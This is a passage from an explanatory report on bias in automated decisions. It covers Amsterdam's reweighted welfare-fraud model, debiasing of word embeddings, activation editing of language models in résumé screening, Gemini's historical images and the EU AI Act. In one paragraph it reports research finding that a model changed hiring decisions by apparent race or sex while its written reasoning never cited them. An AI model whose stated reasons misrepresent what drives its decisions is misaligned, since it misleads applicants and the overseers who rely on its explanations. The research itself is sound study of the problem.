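| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong, out of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

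The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but by the measure in the last row, flags were wrong more often when the applicant was Dutch. Both can be true because officials had judged more of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating (about 60%, compared with 47%, as the second and third rows imply). If those judgements were fair, the model had some reason to flag more non-Dutch people. But if they were prejudiced, the last row doesn't show that the model was fair, because it counts a flag as correct whenever an official agreed with it.

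The city chose to equalise the second row, so that the burden of mistaken investigations would fall evenly on the groups. It did so by reweighting the training data. Suppose the files contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, of whom officials labelled 60 investigation-worthy, and 100 with a Western nationality, of whom they labelled 40. The city could then use these weights:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
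|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |
| Western | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |

Each group now counts as 50 worthy cases and 50 unworthy ones, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same four kinds of case, though its exact numbers were different. The method removes the difference between the groups' labels without testing whether it came from prejudiced officials or from real mistakes in the applications.

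In Amsterdam, reweighting nearly equalized the rates at which people with Western and non-Western nationalities were wrongly flagged in the existing data. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and the gap between full-time parents, whom the model had already treated worse, and other people also widened. Lighthouse Reports describe such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. The underlying theorem is only that an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the usual fairness measures at once when groups have different true rates, so narrowing one gap need not always widen another.

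From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, based on the city's bias analysis. But during the pilot the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the manual process at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

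The reweighting alone can't explain the reversal, because the same reweighted model had looked balanced on the earlier data. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, which would make this an emergent bias. Officials may have applied their vague label differently once the investigations were real. Chance may also have contributed if some groups were small. The pilot's errors went in the same direction as those of the old manual process, for both sex and nationality. This may be a coincidence, or the habits of city staff may have shaped both results, since staff also decided which of the model's flags were mistaken.

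A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, and Lighthouse Reports thinks this problem would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias would have been harder to fix because nobody knew what had caused it. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

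Engineers can also edit what a model has learned instead of changing its training data. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* with a word embedding trained on Google News. The title comes from an analogy that the embedding produced by simple arithmetic on the lists of numbers that represent words.

They first looked for a direction in the embedding that represents gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and in each pair subtracted one word's list of numbers from the other's. The ten differences pointed in roughly similar directions, and the researchers calculated the direction, g, that best summarised them. They measured an occupation's bias as the cosine between its list of numbers, w, and g. Across 327 occupations, the average size of this cosine was 0.08.

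The main step of the correction, which they called neutralising, removes the part of each word that lies along g:

w_g = (w · g) g

new w = (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

The product w · g means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Dividing by the length, ‖w − w_g‖, restores the list's original length. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. This loses some useful information, since English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one, so the researchers also offered a milder version.

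Suppose an embedding has three numbers per word, and the first measures gender. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Neutralising turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Neither word is now any closer to "she" than to "he", but their similarity to each other has only fallen from 0.87 to 0.80.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens throughout the real embedding. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the original embedding and had a program sort them into two clusters without giving it any gender information. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in either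 test.

They ran the same tests on a second method, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender information in the last number of each word's list and then drops that number.

| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before | After | Second method: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct guesses by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

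Neutralising is designed to set each word's measured bias to zero, so a score of zero afterwards is not evidence that the bias has gone. The correction is like deleting the column for sex from a dataset but leaving the proxies. A program that screens résumés could still learn to prefer one cluster of words to the other.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They defined "indirect bias" as the share of the similarity between two gender-neutral words that is due to gender, and estimated it at 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". But the measure uses the same direction g, so it misses any gendered pattern outside that direction.

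The clusters may exaggerate how much bias remains. The words with a strong male bias included "rookie", "teammates" and "knee surgery", and those with a strong female bias included "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program could separate many of these words by topic, such as sport or underwear, without any prejudice about gender roles, and a useful embedding has to make such distinctions. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) tested the neutralised embedding by searching automatically for links between groups of first names and other words. The names still fell into male and female groups, but the most strongly gendered groups had far fewer statistically significant associations than before. The correction had therefore removed some bias but left the grouping by gender, which could bring it back.

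### Editing a language model while it reads a résumé

Karvonen and Marks tried a similar edit on language models and compared it with warning the models not to discriminate. Their hiring tests used four such warnings and 111 real IT résumés, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The warnings stopped working once a request included realistic details. For Mistral Small, an open model, adding a description of Meta increased the gap between Black and white applicants' interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants.

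Small changes to the wording had unpredictable effects, so an employer that tested one version of its instructions would have learned little about the next. With Meta's description added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and came back when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

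The edit works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about one group and over texts about the other. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, u, for race or gender. They then changed each activation, v, as follows:

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about Black people average 6 along the race direction and texts about white people average 2, b is 4. A résumé at 5.5 and another at 2.5 both move to 4, so the model can't use that direction to treat them differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method would have moved both to 0, which may be far from the values the model normally encounters. When Karvonen and Marks tried zeroing, some of Google's Gemma models stopped giving valid answers.

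The edit targeted race and gender together, in every layer and at every token, in four open models. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The directions came from short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on quite different material.

In a test without names, Karvonen and Marks added a line to each résumé saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of that preference, even though the researchers had built it from names and explicit statements about people. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the edit's effect is useful evidence that the models were reacting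 to race.

This success is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's findings. They tested whether gender could still be recovered from an edited embedding, whereas Karvonen and Marks measured decisions and did not try to erase all information about race and gender from their models. Remaining information that a classifier could detect may not affect who gets an interview, but it might affect results in another task. The edit has been tested in only a narrow range of hiring decisions, without detailed job descriptions and with only two races and two sexes.

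The edit shows where the bias is in the model but not how it got there, since it would work equally well whether the bias came from web text, post-training or the request. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description had caused the preference for Black applicants and women, but the gaps were about as large when they removed it. All the requests also warned against discrimination, and those warnings may have made the models overcorrect.

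An outside employer can add a warning to a request, but only the company that runs a commercial model can edit its activations.

### Google's historical pictures

Corrections for bias can also be applied where there is no bias to correct. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and of America's founders, and got pictures of people of several races. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The order on "woke AI" later cited the episode.

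The aim was reasonable for many requests. Somebody who asks for "a lawyer" has not specified a man, but an image generator without any correction may show almost only men. The request for a soldier does not mention race either, but its date and country largely determine what race the soldier would be. A rule that adds variety whenever a request leaves out race and sex will treat these two cases alike. To distinguish them, the system has to recognise when the most likely picture is a stereotype and when it is part of what the user asked for. No single target for the proportions of people can do this, for the same reason that people disagree about what a corrected picture of nurses would look like.

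### Whether post-training removes a bias or hides it

The best direct evidence is still the experiment by Yahia and colleagues, in which stereotypes learned in pre-training largely survived ordinary post-training in small models. For the leading commercial models, researchers have to infer from behaviour whether bias remains. GPT-4 passed explicit tests of prejudice but still sorted words by stereotype. Karvonen and Marks add that a model's own explanations do not help to find a bias. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. Some models passed the simple hiring tests but failed the realistic ones, which also suggests that training and instructions control a bias mainly in the situations they cover.

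That picture is probably right for most current models, but an association that remains after training is not always a hidden bias. A model that had lost every association between women and nursing could not answer a question about who works in hospitals. The association is a problem when it affects decisions that it should not affect. By that standard, post-training has done some good, since the same studies found little bias in many of the situations that developers had prepared for. It may also have overcorrected in others, such as the hiring tests that favoured Black applicants and women. To find out whether a bias has gone, developers therefore need to test realistic decisions for bias in either direction, and repeat the tests whenever the task changes.

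### What European law will require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to do some of this work. They must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The article emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which include feedback loops such as those in predictive policing. Developers must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find.

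The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate. They must also record where the data came from and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The developers of the hospital algorithm would have had to state that they were using cost to measure medical need, and somebody might then have questioned that assumption.

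Checking for bias often requires information that organisations avoid collecting. St George's did not ask applicants about race, and many of pymetrics's clients did not let the company ask. Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Until this year, Article 10 contained a similar permission.

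None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk systems built into products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

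Article 10 sets no numerical limit on bias and does not specify a measure of fairness. Amsterdam examined its data, found a bias, chose a measure and reduced the bias, which is much of what the article requires. The city found the reversal only when it ran the model on new applicants and counted the mistakes again.
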